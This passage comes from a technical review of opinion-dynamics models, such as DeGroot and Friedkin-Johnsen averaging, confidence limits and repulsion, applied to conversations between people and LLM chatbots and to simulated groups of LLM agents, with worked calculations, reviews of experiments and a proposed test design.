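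*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Akbar, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this distinction with simulated discussions among 20 LLM agents. The researchers stored each agent's opinion as a number outside the LLM. The LLM turned that number into a comment, a second LLM request scored the comment for the listeners, and a formula updated the listeners' numbers. Some agents were stubborn, meaning that one comment barely changed their opinions. When the formula also kept pulling agents back toward their first opinions, the camps stayed apart, close to where Friedkin and Johnsen's model puts them (R² between 0.93 and 0.99 for four LLMs). When the researchers removed this pull in a test with one of the LLMs, the same stubborn agents gradually came to nearly agree. The close fit shows that the simulation works as the researchers intended, but it provides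 little evidence about how an LLM's stance changes when no formula controls it.

### Refusing to listen, and recoiling

In some models, not everyone influences everyone else. Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, have random pairs of people meet, and their opinions move closer only if they already differ by less than a threshold. Otherwise, in the paper's words, people "do not even bother to discuss." The threshold mostly determines how many clusters of opinion survive, while the size of each step mainly affects how long opinions take to settle.

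In Hegselmann and Krause's version, everyone averages all the opinions within a fixed distance of their own. They simulated 625 people with random starting opinions between 0 and 1. With a distance of 0.01, the people ended up with 38 different opinions. With 0.15 they formed two camps, and with 0.25 they reached consensus.

If both parties have the same limit, the model predicts that they will agree if they start within it and that otherwise neither will ever move. But a chatbot replies to everybody, so it makes more sense to give the two sides different limits. Suppose the person considers only positions within 2 points of their own, the AI considers every position, and they start 3.46 points apart. Under the averaging rule, the AI moves halfway toward the person, which leaves a gap of 1.73. That is within the person's limit, so in the next round both move to the midpoint.

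In this model, the AI's concession makes persuasion possible, whereas in Friedkin and Johnsen's model every concession reduces the AI's influence. A researcher could distinguish the two models by recruiting people whose opinions start far from the AI's and randomly assigning the AI to concede early or stand firm.

In other models, people move away from views they find too distant. *Preventing Extreme Polarization of Political Attitudes* (Axelrod, Daymude and Forrest, 2021) uses a rule in which a person moves a fixed fraction of the distance toward any opinion within their tolerance, and the same fraction of the distance away from any opinion outside it. Suppose a person is at 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a tolerance of 0.15 and a fraction of 0.25. Meeting someone at 0.5 moves them to 0.425. Meeting someone at 0.1 moves them to 0.475, which is a bigger step because the distance is larger.

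If both parties follow this rule, the result depends on whether the initial gap between their opinions is smaller or larger than the tolerance. *Polarization in Attraction-Repulsion Models* (2020) similarly finds two kinds of final state, consensus and polarization. A physics review, *Opinion dynamics* (2025), adds that repulsion can push people past the most extreme opinion anyone held at the start.

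This can happen with a chatbot even while the gap is closing. Put a minus sign in front of a in the averaging model, so that the person recoils while the AI follows. The gap now changes by the factor 1 + a − b, which is below 1 whenever the AI follows faster than the person recoils. With the person at 3, the AI at 5, a recoil of 0.1 and an AI share of 0.3, they meet at

(0.3 × 3 − 0.1 × 5)/(0.3 − 0.1) = 2.

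The user's opinion becomes more extreme and the chatbot's moves toward it, until the two agree on a position more extreme than either started with.

Attachment to the starting opinion makes the recoil much smaller. With s = −0.1 and w = 0.3 in Friedkin and Johnsen's formula, the person stops at 2.86. Similarly, Axelrod and colleagues found that even a weak pull toward one's own starting position could prevent polarization in their simulated populations. They also describe the evidence for repulsion as mixed. It appears in the US Senate and on social media, but not always when researchers bring people together to exchange opinions. For a polite chatbot, a small or zero recoil seems the better first guess.

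### Fitting the models to one gap

Jiang and colleagues converted their original nine-point ratings to a five-point scale. With the standard chatbot in their experiment, the average gap fell from 3.46 to 1.71 points on that scale, so the final gap was 0.494 times the first. Many pairs of s and w produce that ratio, to within about a hundredth of a point.

| Susceptibility s | Mirroring weight w | Person moves | AI moves | Final gap |
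|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 1.19 | 1.71 |
| 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.70 |
| 0.41 | 0.25 | 1.19 | 0.57 | 1.71 |

In the top row, the person hardly moved and the AI yielded a lot. In the bottom row, the person moved twice as far as the AI. The gap formula is symmetric in s and w, so swapping them changes how far each one moved but not the gap. Measuring the gap more precisely or adding participants therefore won't help determine who moved more.

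Measuring each side separately does help. If the person moves P toward the AI, the AI moves A toward the person and the first gap is D, the settled equations give

s = P/(D − A) and w = A/(D − P).

The AI moved 1.19 points, and people must have moved at least 0.56, probably not much more. Using 0.56 for people gives s = 0.56/2.27 ≈ 0.25, and the AI's shift gives w = 1.19/2.90 ≈ 0.41. These values are in the second row.

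These weights describe averages. If half the participants had a susceptibility of 0.5 and the other half ignored the AI, a firm AI would produce an average of 0.25, which wouldn't describe any individual participant. Estimating s for one person is hard unless the AI ends up far from where that person started. If random error gives a person's change a standard deviation of 0.93 points, as in the earlier example on a scale of 0 to 10, the error in s is about 0.16 when the AI's final stance is 6 points from the person's start. When the distance is half a point, the error is almost 1.9, which is too large for the estimate to be useful. Akbar and colleagues had the same problem with their simulated agents. To estimate stubbornness, they had to exclude every exchange in which the speaker and listener already nearly agreed.

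The calculation also assumes that the conversation had settled, but the repeated-averaging model fits the same numbers without that assumption. Participants sent at least five messages, and if a + b is 0.13, the gap after five exchanges is 3.46 × 0.87⁵, or 1.72. The two models' predictions differ only if the conversation continues.

| Gap after | Repeated averaging, a + b = 0.13 | Friedkin and Johnsen, s = 0.25, w = 0.41 |
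|---|---|---|
| 5 exchanges | 1.72 | 1.70 |
| 10 exchanges | 0.86 | 1.71 |
| 20 exchanges | 0.21 | 1.71 |

Doubling the length of the conversation halves the remaining gap in one model and does nothing in the other. Stopping some participants after five exchanges and others after ten, at random, would be a cheap way to find out which is closer. (Comparing short and long conversations that people chose for themselves would not, because people who are getting somewhere may talk for longer.)

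But a gap that stops shrinking doesn't prove that anyone is attached to a starting opinion. Hegselmann and Krause show this with two people, one of whom never moves. The other averages, but with a weight that falls over time. If the weight in round t is 1/t, starting from the second round, the mover still gets all the way to agreement, because those weights add up to infinity. If it is 1/t², the remaining gap is the original one multiplied by

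(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)…

and this product settles at one half. A gap of 3.46 would end at 1.73, close to the one that Jiang and colleagues measured, even though neither side feels any pull toward its starting position. Both sides in their experiment did change less often as conversations went on, so this kind of hardening is a realistic alternative.

To separate hardening from attachment, the researcher could use the system prompt to shift the AI's stance after the conversation has settled. If the stance moves by 2 points, a person with a stable susceptibility of 0.25 should move by half a point, and a person who has hardened should not move. After the chat ends, a person attached to their starting opinion should drift back toward it, while a person who has only hardened should keep the opinion they held at the end.

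### Giving the AI a default stance

In Friedkin and Johnsen's model, the AI keeps feeling the pull of m0, the position it took at the start. That makes sense for a person, whose first opinion comes from their own life. An AI's first position may come from one sentence in a system prompt, and the position it drifts toward afterwards may be its default stance, d. The extension is to replace m0 with d in the AI's equation:

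new m = (1 − w)d + w·h.

Nothing else in the derivation changes, so

h* = [(1 − s)h0 + s(1 − w)d]/(1 − sw)

m* = [(1 − w)d + w(1 − s)h0]/(1 − sw).

The AI's assigned starting stance no longer affects where the two settle. An AI that begins at 10 and one that begins at 0 bring the person to the same final position if they share a default, although the first few exchanges will look very different. The final gap is now a fraction of the distance between the person's starting position and the AI's default. If a researcher assigns the AI a stance far from both, most of the narrowing may come from the AI returning to its default.

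When s equals 1, the person has no attachment to the starting opinion and adopts the AI's stance. The formula then reduces to h* = d for any mirroring weight below 1. For example, a person starts at 2 and talks with an AI that has a default of 6 and a mirroring weight of 0.9. The AI's first reply is at 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 2, or 2.4. The person adopts 2.4, and the next two replies are at 2.76 and about 3.08. Each reply is within half a point of what the person has just said, so a reader of the transcript would probably call the AI sycophantic. But after seven exchanges, the person has moved more than half the distance to 6.

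The person ends up at the AI's default because only the AI has a fixed position to return to. But this result requires a person with no attachment to their starting opinion, and few people are like that on questions they care about. At s = 0.9, the same person would stop at 3.9. At the opposite extreme, if the AI has effectively no default (w = 1) and the person has at least some attachment, both end up exactly at the person's starting opinion.

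Akbar and colleagues' simulations show how a small, steady pull can determine where a group ends up. When the agents had almost no attachment, every group reached agreement, but in different places. From an average starting opinion of 0.50, groups running on GPT-5.4 agreed at 0.50, those on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.15 and those on Llama 4 Scout at 0.01. The question was about a made-up policy, so the models weren't expressing a view they had picked up in training. The differences came from a slant in how the models wrote or read comments, which added up over 20 rounds because nothing pulled the agents back.

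#### What the default does to the estimates

The extension changes what Jiang and colleagues' numbers imply about their AI. Put the person's start at 0 and the AI's at 3.46. On average the person finished at about 0.56 and the AI at 2.27. The person's equation doesn't contain d, so the susceptibility is still 0.25. The AI's equation gives

w = (d − 2.27)/(d − 0.56),

which depends entirely on a number that nobody measured.

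| Default stance d | Implied mirroring weight w |
|---|---|
| 3.46 (same as the assigned start) | 0.41 |
| 3.00 | 0.30 |
| 2.50 | 0.12 |
| 2.27 (same as the AI's final stance) | 0 |

With a default of 2.27, the AI would have made the same move without any influence from people. The estimate of how much people were influenced is therefore more reliable than the estimate of how much the AI was, even though the AI's movement was the study's clearest result.

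Reality is probably somewhere between the two versions of the equation. The software resends the system prompt with every message, so the assigned side always remains part of the AI's input. A more careful model would have the AI return to a blend of m0 and d, but the proportions of that blend are another unknown. A researcher can estimate the proportions only by varying the assigned start while keeping the user's side the same.

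#### Coming back for another conversation

A new chat without stored memory resets the AI's stance but not the person's opinion, so the effect of many conversations depends on which opinion the person is attached to when each one starts. If that is still the original h0, each conversation ends with the same opinions as the last.

If the person instead treats their latest opinion as their own, each conversation starts from a new h0. With s at 0.25 and w at 0.41, the person moves s(1 − w)/(1 − sw), or about 16%, of the remaining distance to the default in each conversation. That leaves 84% of the original distance after one conversation, 49% after four and about 10% after thirteen. The person's opinion converges to d even though they are fairly stubborn within each conversation. A one-session experiment can't distinguish a permanent attachment from one that moves with the person's opinion,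 but the difference is large for someone who talks to a chatbot every week.

### Assumptions that may fail for an AI

Flache and colleagues warn that a model of social influence can be accurate in one setting and fail in another, and that the field has produced far more theory than data. A conversation with an AI is very different from the settings these models were written for.

**Fixed weights.** In Friedkin and Johnsen's general framework, every weight may change from one period to the next. To get a formula, they hold all the weights constant, a case they call static conditions. An AI's mirroring weight is unlikely to stay constant, because the user's own words make up a growing share of its input. In five-turn tests by Nogueira and colleagues, models took the user's side much more often at the end than at the beginning.

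If w rises, the person can drift back toward their first opinion, because the AI's stated opinion moves closer to theirs. In the example with a first gap of 3.46, the person settles 0.57 points closer to the AI when w is 0.41. If w later climbs to 0.7, they settle only 0.31 points from where they started. A weight may also depend on what the other side says. An AI that yields to a good argument but ignores a bare "I disagree" has two mirroring weights, and an average of the two won't predict either conversation.

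**Opinions as single numbers.** Averaging treats an AI at 5 as a moderate, even if the researcher assigned the 5 because the AI refused to answer. There's no reason a refusal should draw a person at 8 toward the middle. Deffuant and colleagues also tried giving each person a list of yes-or-no opinions on several subjects. A similar list might suit chatbots better, because a conversation can change most of a user's reasons for a view without changing the overall rating.

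Averaging with positive weights also keeps both opinions within their starting range, so a person at 7 and an AI at 8 can never reach 10. This rules out delusional spirals by assumption. Studying them requires a different kind of model, such as a Bayesian one in which each agreeable reply counts as new evidence.

Friedkin and Johnsen assume that the causes in their model fully determine people's opinions, but an AI's answers vary by chance even when the input is identical. Under their rule, chance variation in one reply affects opinions for a few exchanges and then fades, because each side is pulled back toward its initial opinion. Under repeated averaging, the same variation permanently shifts the opinion that both sides converge on, so two identical people could reach agreement with the same AI on different opinions.

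A chatbot without shared memory needs a separate m for every conversation, because its stance in one conversation has no effect on its stance in another. In a network model, each member has a single opinion that all of their contacts can see and change. If Ann changes Carl's opinion on Monday, Ben encounters the changed opinion when he talks to Carl on Tuesday. Ann can't influence Ben through the chatbot this way unless the company later trains on her chats. Modeling the chatbot as one network member connected to everybody would let opinions flow between users who have no contact, which matters a great deal for predictions about whole populations.

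**A stance that depends on the prompt.** In the models, a person can move the other party only by holding an opinion, but chatbot users can also give instructions. Suppose a user and an AI are both at 3, the default is 5, and the user types, "Now give me the best case for the other side." The AI's next reply is at 8. Fitting the equation to that reply gives a mirroring weight of −1.5, as if the AI were reacting against the user's opinion, when it was following the user's instruction.

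The default d also varies with the prompt, so a researcher who measures it with one phrasing and then lets participants write in their own words may be using the wrong value from the first message. It is safest to measure d several times, using different neutral phrasings and the same system prompt that participants will get, and to check how much the predicted h* changes across the results. With s at 0.25 and w at 0.41, each point of error in d moves the person's predicted final opinion by only 0.16 points but the AI's by 0.66.

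## Testing whether the models predict where opinions end

Repeated averaging and the Friedkin-Johnsen model can fit the same short conversation but predict different final opinions for a longer one. Researchers have to test the models on conversations not used to fit them, because a closer fit to finished conversations won't show which model is right. They have run versions of this test with groups of people and, more recently, with groups of LLMs. Attachment to a starting opinion seems to matter for people but hardly at all for LLMs.

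### What a fair test requires

A fair test fits a model's weights to some conversations and scores its predictions on others. A model with enough adjustable weights can fit almost any set of conversations, including their random errors, so a close fit to the same data is little evidence that it predicts well. Researchers should hold out whole conversations rather than individual ratings, because two ratings from one conversation share a person, a topic and an AI. Holding out whole topics is a stricter test and closer to predicting a new debate.

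The predictions also have to beat simple rules. One rule is that nobody's opinion changes, which is hard to beat when most people barely move. Another is that everyone moves to the AI's default stance, whatever anyone says. If a model of mutual influence does no better than these rules, its fit is not evidence of influence.

A model's predictions of speed, path and end point need separate scores. Suppose a person's opinion starts at 2 and an AI's at 8, the gap between them halves with every exchange, and they converge on 3. A model that predicts the same halving but convergence on 5 gets the speed right and the end point wrong by 2 points. The path can matter too, because an AI that yields early and later returns to its default may finish where it began, and comparing only its first and last positions would miss the change.

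Researchers also choose how far ahead to predict. They often feed in the actual opinions after each round and predict only the next round, so errors don't accumulate. A rule that predicts 0.02 too low each round, on a scale from 0 to 1, looks excellent by this measure. If they instead run the rule forward from the starting opinions for 30 rounds, and nothing corrects the error, its final prediction is 0.6 too low.

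### Groups of people

The longest series of tests with people comes from the sociologist Noah Friedkin and his co-authors. Friedkin, Jia and Bullo (2016), in *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power*, put 120 students into 30 groups of four, and each group discussed 15 dilemmas. The students said how confident, from 0 to 100, they would need to be to choose a risky, high-payoff option over a safer, low-payoff one. They wrote down an answer privately, talked until opinions settled (typically after 11 minutes) and answered again. Then each student divided 100 points among the group's members, including themselves, to show whose opinions had shaped their final answer.

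The researchers used these points directly as weights in Friedkin and Johnsen's model, without fitting any parameters. Across 1,800 answers, the predicted and actual final opinions had a correlation of 0.87. The correlation for changes in opinion was 0.81, which means the model accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in how people moved. The second correlation is more impressive because final opinions are easy to predict when people hardly move.

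The prediction isn't quite a forecast, because the students reported the weights after the discussion. A student who ended up close to Maria's answer may have credited her with influence for that reason. The data would allow a stricter test, using the weights from a group's first ten dilemmas to predict its opinions on the last five. The published comparison uses only a constant as its baseline. The average of a group's starting opinions would be more demanding, since people in a small group under pressure to agree often end up near it.

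The model also seems to have given too much weight to people's first opinions. When Friedkin and colleagues predicted students' final opinions from both the model's predictions and the students' first opinions, the first opinions had a coefficient of −0.28. That coefficient would be about zero if the model had weighted first opinions correctly. Perhaps students overstated their independence when they handed out the points.

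Students whose opinions had shaped the group's earlier decisions gave more weight to their own opinion on the next dilemma, and this link grew stronger over the 15 dilemmas. If the same happens with chatbots, an AI that keeps conceding would gradually make its user harder to persuade. Testing that would require many conversations with the same people.

*How truth wins in opinion dynamics along issue sequences* (Friedkin and Bullo, 2017) examines questions that, unlike dilemmas about risk, have a right answer. Earlier experiments on such questions had produced mixed findings about when groups reach the truth and when they abandon it. Friedkin and Bullo report that a general opinion-dynamics model substantially clarifies how groups reach the truth.

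*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) likewise describes Friedkin and Johnsen's model as experimentally validated for small and medium-sized groups, unlike many others. As Ristache and colleagues note, Friedkin and Bullo stressed that no other model had been tested in a consistent series of experiments with people. By that account, models with a confidence limit or with repulsion had no comparable experimental record in 2017, which is a reason to trust them less but doesn't show that they are wrong.

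A direct test would compare the share of the gap between their own position and the AI's that people close when they start at different distances. Under fixed weights, the share is the same at every distance. Under a confidence limit, it drops to zero beyond some distance, and under repulsion it becomes negative. The spoken conversations about feminism by Frantzi and colleagues allow a rough version of this test. If the AI that argued "not far enough" stood at 0, people who started at 2 closed about 10% of the distance and people who started at 8 closed about 21%, compared with the control group. The British participants who disagreed with the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments also moved more than average. Neither result looks like a confidence limit or general repulsion, although a minority could move away from the AI's position without this being visible in the average.

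### The speed and end point of agreement among LLMs

LLMs are much cheaper to test than people, so researchers can run hundreds of discussions and vary the starting opinions. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) connected 20 agents in networks, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and let them discuss topics such as bitcoin, euthanasia and remote work for 80 rounds. Each agent started for, against or neutral on the topic and saw only its neighbors' messages. Another LLM scored every message, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

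DeGroot's averaging model predicted the speed well. In a network, the factor by which disagreement shrinks each round is the size of the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights, written |λ₂|, so disagreement should halve every

ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

rounds. A factor of 0.87 gives about five rounds. The halving times that Yazici and colleagues measured followed this curve closely. In the bitcoin discussions, the standard deviation of opinions fell exponentially from about 0.4 to about 0.1.

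However, the researchers had written the weights into the system prompts, telling some agents to rely 80% on their own opinion and others 60%. So the match partly shows that the LLMs followed instructions. When the prompts left out the weights, the final disagreement was about twice as large (0.165 compared with 0.083).

DeGroot's model did not accurately predict where opinions ended. It predicts that a group will settle on a weighted average of its starting opinions, but the final opinions differed from that average by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. When opinions were sorted into for, neutral and against, the model's predictions were right 32% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

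That test was harder on DeGroot's model than it looks. The average of 20 randomly chosen starting opinions is nearly always close to the middle, with a standard deviation of about 0.09 if everyone has equal weight, so the model predicted much the same end point every time and had little variation to get right. The researchers' 150 extra experiments on bitcoin and veganism are better evidence, because these groups began with a large majority on one side. Groups that started against bitcoin tended to stay against it, while groups that started in favor could still turn against it. Veganism showed the opposite pattern. Starting opinions had some effect, but groups also tended to move in a particular direction depending on the topic.

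### Why a close fit can mislead

A few weeks later, *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported that some LLMs followed the classical models closely. The researchers had five agents discuss "What kind of person is Noah?" for 20 rounds, then fitted the classical models' weights to the resulting opinions. DeepSeek V3 followed DeGroot's model almost perfectly, with a total error of 0.0087. Qwen 2.5 came next at 0.107, and Mistral Large had the worst fit at 1.10.

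These errors were measured on the same discussions used to fit the weights. DeGroot's model has 20 free weights for five agents, and 20 rounds provide only 95 opinions to predict. If a group reaches agreement early, the remaining rounds are also easy to fit, because people or agents who already agree will stay in agreement under any averaging weights. From that point on, predicting no change would be just as accurate.

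He and colleagues also fitted Friedkin and Johnsen's model, and for every LLM, it fitted less well than DeGroot's. However, they fitted the two models to different discussions, and the prompts in those used for Friedkin and Johnsen's model also reminded agents of their initial opinions. The comparison therefore can't show which model describes a given discussion better. On the same discussions, Friedkin and Johnsen's model should fit at least as well, because DeGroot's model is the special case with no attachment to a starting opinion.

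The choice of topic probably explains much of the disagreement with Yazici and colleagues. The researchers made Noah up so that the LLMs would have no default stance on him, whereas LLMs are trained on a great deal of text about bitcoin. Removing the default stance makes simple averaging look more accurate than it would be in a political discussion.

### Separating influence from the default

Among these experiments, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) came closest to a fair test in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*. They ran discussions among 30 agents on climate change, vaccines and gun control, using Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. For each combination of LLM and topic, they fitted eight opinion models to some runs and scored them on eight other runs with different starting conditions. Two of the opinion models included no influence between agents.

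Adding a pull toward a single opinion, the same for every agent regardless of its assigned opinion, improved the predictions most. It cut the error in the predicted group average by 81% to 88% for Llama and 56% to 66% for Qwen. For Gemma, it improved the prediction on two topics but made it slightly worse on climate change. Adding either attachment to starting opinions or extra weight for like-minded neighbors made almost no difference.

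The fitted weights show how little the start mattered. If agents give weight λ₀ to their starting opinion and λ_b to a default b, and the group's average starts at m₀, that average settles close to

(λ₀m₀ + λ_b b) / (λ₀ + λ_b).

The other weights, on an agent's current opinion and on its neighbors' opinions, affect how quickly opinions change but largely cancel out of the average. The table applies this formula to opinions on gun control, on a scale from −1 to 1.

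| LLM | Default | Weight on neighbors | Weight on starting opinion | Predicted end if the group starts at −0.5 | If it starts at +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.40 | 0.165 | 0.002 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.85 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.64 | 0.051 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Moving the average starting opinion by one point moves the predicted final opinion by 0.12 for Llama and by almost nothing for the others. This is surprising because the prompts kept reminding agents of their starting opinions.

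Simple rules that assumed no influence between agents made the best predictions for several combinations of LLM and topic, on at least one of the main measures. The best-fitting weights on neighbors were above zero, so the agents probably did influence each other, but one could often have predicted the group's final average without accounting for the discussion.

Part of the apparent default may come from the measurement. Probine and colleagues scored opinions by comparing their sentence embeddings with those of one text for the proposal and one against it. Until an agent had posted, they scored the prompt that assigned its opinion. If posts score higher than prompts that express the same opinion, all agents will seem to drift in the same direction. The researchers acknowledge that the pull may include such effects.

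Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, provide a check on this, because they also measured what each LLM answered without an assigned opinion. They had two agents discuss 12 statements for five rounds and asked for a rating from −2 to 2 after each round. Their Bayesian model divides every shift into four parts:

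- a pull toward the other agent's current opinion (interaction)
- a pull toward the LLM's own view of the topic (topic bias)
- a pull toward agreeing with whatever the statement says (agreement bias)
- a pull on the second speaker toward the first speaker's opening opinion (anchoring)

As with single ratings, using both a statement and its opposite separates the LLM's view of the topic from its tendency to agree. The model also estimates how strong each pull is and how quickly it fades.

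For all six LLMs, topic bias alone explained more of the shifts than any other part. Agents generally drifted toward the opinion the LLM gave when it wasn't assigned one, so this default opinion can't be only a product of the scoring. The researchers also trained copies of Mixtral, an open model, on Telegram messages with different views of climate change, and the opinions the copies drifted toward changed with the training. A company that retrains its chatbot could therefore change where opinions end up in conversations without changing how strongly the chatbot responds to users.

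Interaction mattered about as much as topic bias, or more, for GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the two most capable LLMs in the experiment. Their opinions also moved least, so interaction accounted for a large share of a small total shift. The stronger models of late 2026 may follow the same pattern, but these experiments don't include them. Brockers and colleagues tested their model with a leave-one-out method, which normally drops one observation at a time and keeps the rest of the conversation. This is a weaker test than predicting opinions on new topics.

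Agreement bias can determine the end point by itself. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, 2025), 140 agents discussed whether a ship remains the same after someone replaces all its parts. They ended up agreeing with the statement both when it was that the ship remains the same and when it was that it doesn't, so no single default answer could explain both results. The agents ran on small models from 2023 and 2024. Brockers and colleagues found hardly any agreement bias in GPT-4o mini or Grok, so newer chatbots may be less prone to it.

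### Small drifts that add up

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) bases its update rule on single exchanges. The experiment gave each of eight small LLMs a stated confidence in a claim, from 5% to 95%, then a message from a peer with its own confidence, and recorded the LLM's new confidence. The 45 claims included true ones, popular falsehoods and open questions. The experiment used four message styles and a control condition without a message, for a total of 73,080 measurements.

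The rule measured from these isolated exchanges was then used to predict real discussions in 640 groups of 12 agents over eight rounds. This is a good test because none of the data behind the rule came from such discussions. When predicting one round ahead, DeGroot's model made errors 1.28 to 4.05 times as large as those of the measured rule. The comparison was a little unfair because DeGroot's model used a fixed weight of 0.5 instead of one fitted to the LLMs. Its larger failure was predicting the wrong direction of change. When Qwen2.5-3B agents discussed a false claim, their confidence in it fell, but DeGroot's model predicted a rise toward the group's starting average.

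A small drift in each exchange is enough to cause this. If every round raises the average confidence by 0.02, a group that starts at 0.3 reaches 0.9 after 30 rounds, and one that starts at 0.4 gets there five rounds sooner. The starting opinion then mainly affects how long the drift takes.

Dhayalkar also reports that 5% to 24% of updates moved away from the peer, and interprets this as active repulsion. But some of this movement could come from the default. Suppose an LLM at 0.5 would fall to 0.4 without any message, but a peer at 0.8 limits the fall to 0.45. The LLM has moved away from the peer even though the peer's influence was attractive. The control condition suggests such cases are common. Between 22% and 68% of updates fell outside the range between the two opinions, but only 4% to 38% did so against the LLM's own drift, and the latter figure was below 13% for every LLM except the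 smallest.

These results rule out plain averaging and the usual confidence-limit models, which never move an opinion outside that range. They don't rule out averaging with a default. The default acts like an extra group member whose opinion never changes, so it can pull an agent's opinion beyond those of everyone it has talked to. Dhayalkar didn't test that model, and testing it on the same data would be a useful next step.

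In Dhayalkar's groups of 12, changing the shape of the network moved the final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the LLM moved it by up to 0.82. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, found that the network did matter, since separate camps could survive when agents mostly had neighbors who shared their opinion, and opinions converged more easily when there was more contact across camps. But Dhayalkar compared shapes such as rings and stars, whereas Cau and colleagues changed how often like-minded agents were neighbors. Cau and colleagues also used the rule that moves an opinion one point for each accepted or rejected argument, as in the climate debates between two LLMs, so part of their result depends on that rule.

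### Mixed groups of people and AI agents

If mixed groups of people and LLMs behaved like something between the two, testing each separately would be enough. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) reports early data on how mixed groups behave. The researchers filled a 5 by 5 grid with statements for and against the claim that red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. In each of eight rounds, a participant at each position read the statements from neighboring positions, chose one and rewrote it. The participants were all people, all Grok 4 Fast agents or an equal mix of the two.

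An LLM scored each statement as −1, 0 or 1. Polarization is the variance of these scores, so it starts near 1 for a group split almost evenly between −1 and 1, and is 0 when everyone in a group has the same score.

| Network | Times run | Final polarization | Correlation between neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 1 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| AI only | 21 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Half people, half AI | 1 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

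The mixed network ended up less polarized than either the human network or the AI network. If that result holds up, averaging the results for people and AI would not predict how polarized a mixed group becomes. But the researchers ran the human and mixed networks only once each and call the findings preliminary.

The AI networks' average of 0.36 has a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.49 over 21 runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 between runs. If the human and mixed networks vary as much, the difference between a single run of each has a standard deviation of about 0.42, so the observed difference of 0.25 could easily be due to chance. Detecting a true difference of that size with 90% power would require about 30 networks of each kind, or roughly 9,000 people.

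The instructions also limit what the experiment can show about opinions. Participants had to choose the answer that "this group would most likely agree with" and then revise it to reflect the group's likely views. Someone who is certain that red meat is harmless could honestly give a compromise answer. When Gaubert and colleagues asked the agents in AI networks for their own opinions instead, final polarization rose from 0.36 to 0.57, a change almost as large as the difference between the human and mixed networks.

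Each person in the experiment took one turn and left, and a new participant took over a different position, so nobody could change their mind over several rounds. The grid therefore shows how statements change as they pass from one participant to the next. It doesn't measure a person's susceptibility to an AI, and the researchers didn't fit an opinion-dynamics model to estimate it.

### A test for one person and one AI

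None of these experiments fits a model to conversations between a person and an AI and then uses it to predict new ones. Probine and colleagues point out that their fitting method could work on real interactions once the data exist. The main difference from modeling a group of LLMs is that the person and the AI need different rules, since people seem to stay close to their starting opinions and LLMs to a default opinion.

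Suppose a person starts at 2 on a scale of 0 to 10, and the AI is assigned a starting opinion of 10 but has a default of 6. The candidate models predict quite different final opinions when given the rough weights from Jiang and colleagues' experiment (s = 0.25 and w = 0.41, or 0.05 and 0.08 per exchange for repeated averaging).

| Prediction | Person ends at | AI ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes | 2.0 | 10.0 |
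| The AI returns to its default and the person stays put | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Both move to the AI's default | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Repeated averaging | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Friedkin and Johnsen, AI attached to its assigned start | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| Friedkin and Johnsen, AI attached to its default | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| The same with a slight recoil by the person (s = −0.1) | 1.8 | 4.3 |

The experiment could have 2,400 participants and 20 topics. The researchers would first measure the AI's default stance on every topic. They would then assign the AI's starting side at random and end each conversation after 5, 10 or 20 exchanges, also chosen at random. Participants would rate their opinion before and after the conversation, and the researchers would use a separate request to record the AI's stance after every exchange. A control group would give both ratings without having a conversation.

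The researchers would fit every model on 14 topics and publish its predictions for the other six before looking at those results. For each new topic, they could use the measured default and the opinions stated before the conversation, but nothing from the conversation. To compare speed, they would check how much of the total movement had happened by 5 and 10 exchanges. They would use the AI's stance after each exchange to test the predicted path of its opinion, and the conversations of 20 exchanges to test the predicted end points for the person and the AI separately.

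Long conversations are worth including because the two models' predictions differ more in them. In the earlier example based on Jiang and colleagues' experiment, where people account for about a third of the narrowing, repeated averaging predicts that people will move 0.28 points further on the five-point scale after 10 exchanges than after 5, and 0.48 points further after 20 than after 5. Friedkin and Johnsen's model predicts almost no difference. If people's changes have a standard deviation of 1 point (an assumed figure), detecting the first difference takes about 270 people per stopping point, and the second about 90. With six topics held out and half the AIs arguing against the participant, 2,400 people would provide about 120 such conversations per stopping point.

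No model can predict individual ratings perfectly. If an answer on the 0 to 10 scale has a random error of 0.66 points, even someone who knew each person's true final opinion would miss the reported one by about 0.5 points on average. The researchers should report this limit next to the models' errors, as Brockers and colleagues did for LLMs. Variation in the AI's replies sets a second limit, which they can measure by rerunning the replies from the same transcript. To pass the test, a model would have to come close to both limits on new topics and clearly beat the simple rules. These experiments have not yet tested any of the models this way.

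## Extending the prediction from one conversation to a population

Even a model that predicted every conversation between one person and one AI would leave out two features of a population. The same AI talks with millions of people, so a lean in its default stance reaches all of them. People also talk with each other, so the AI can indirectly influence those who never use it.

### One AI with many users

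In the simplest case, the AI's stance is again w parts the user's current opinion h and 1 − w parts a default d, which is now the same for everyone. The gap between the AI and the user is then (1 − w)(d − h). The user closes a share s of it, so one conversation moves the user by

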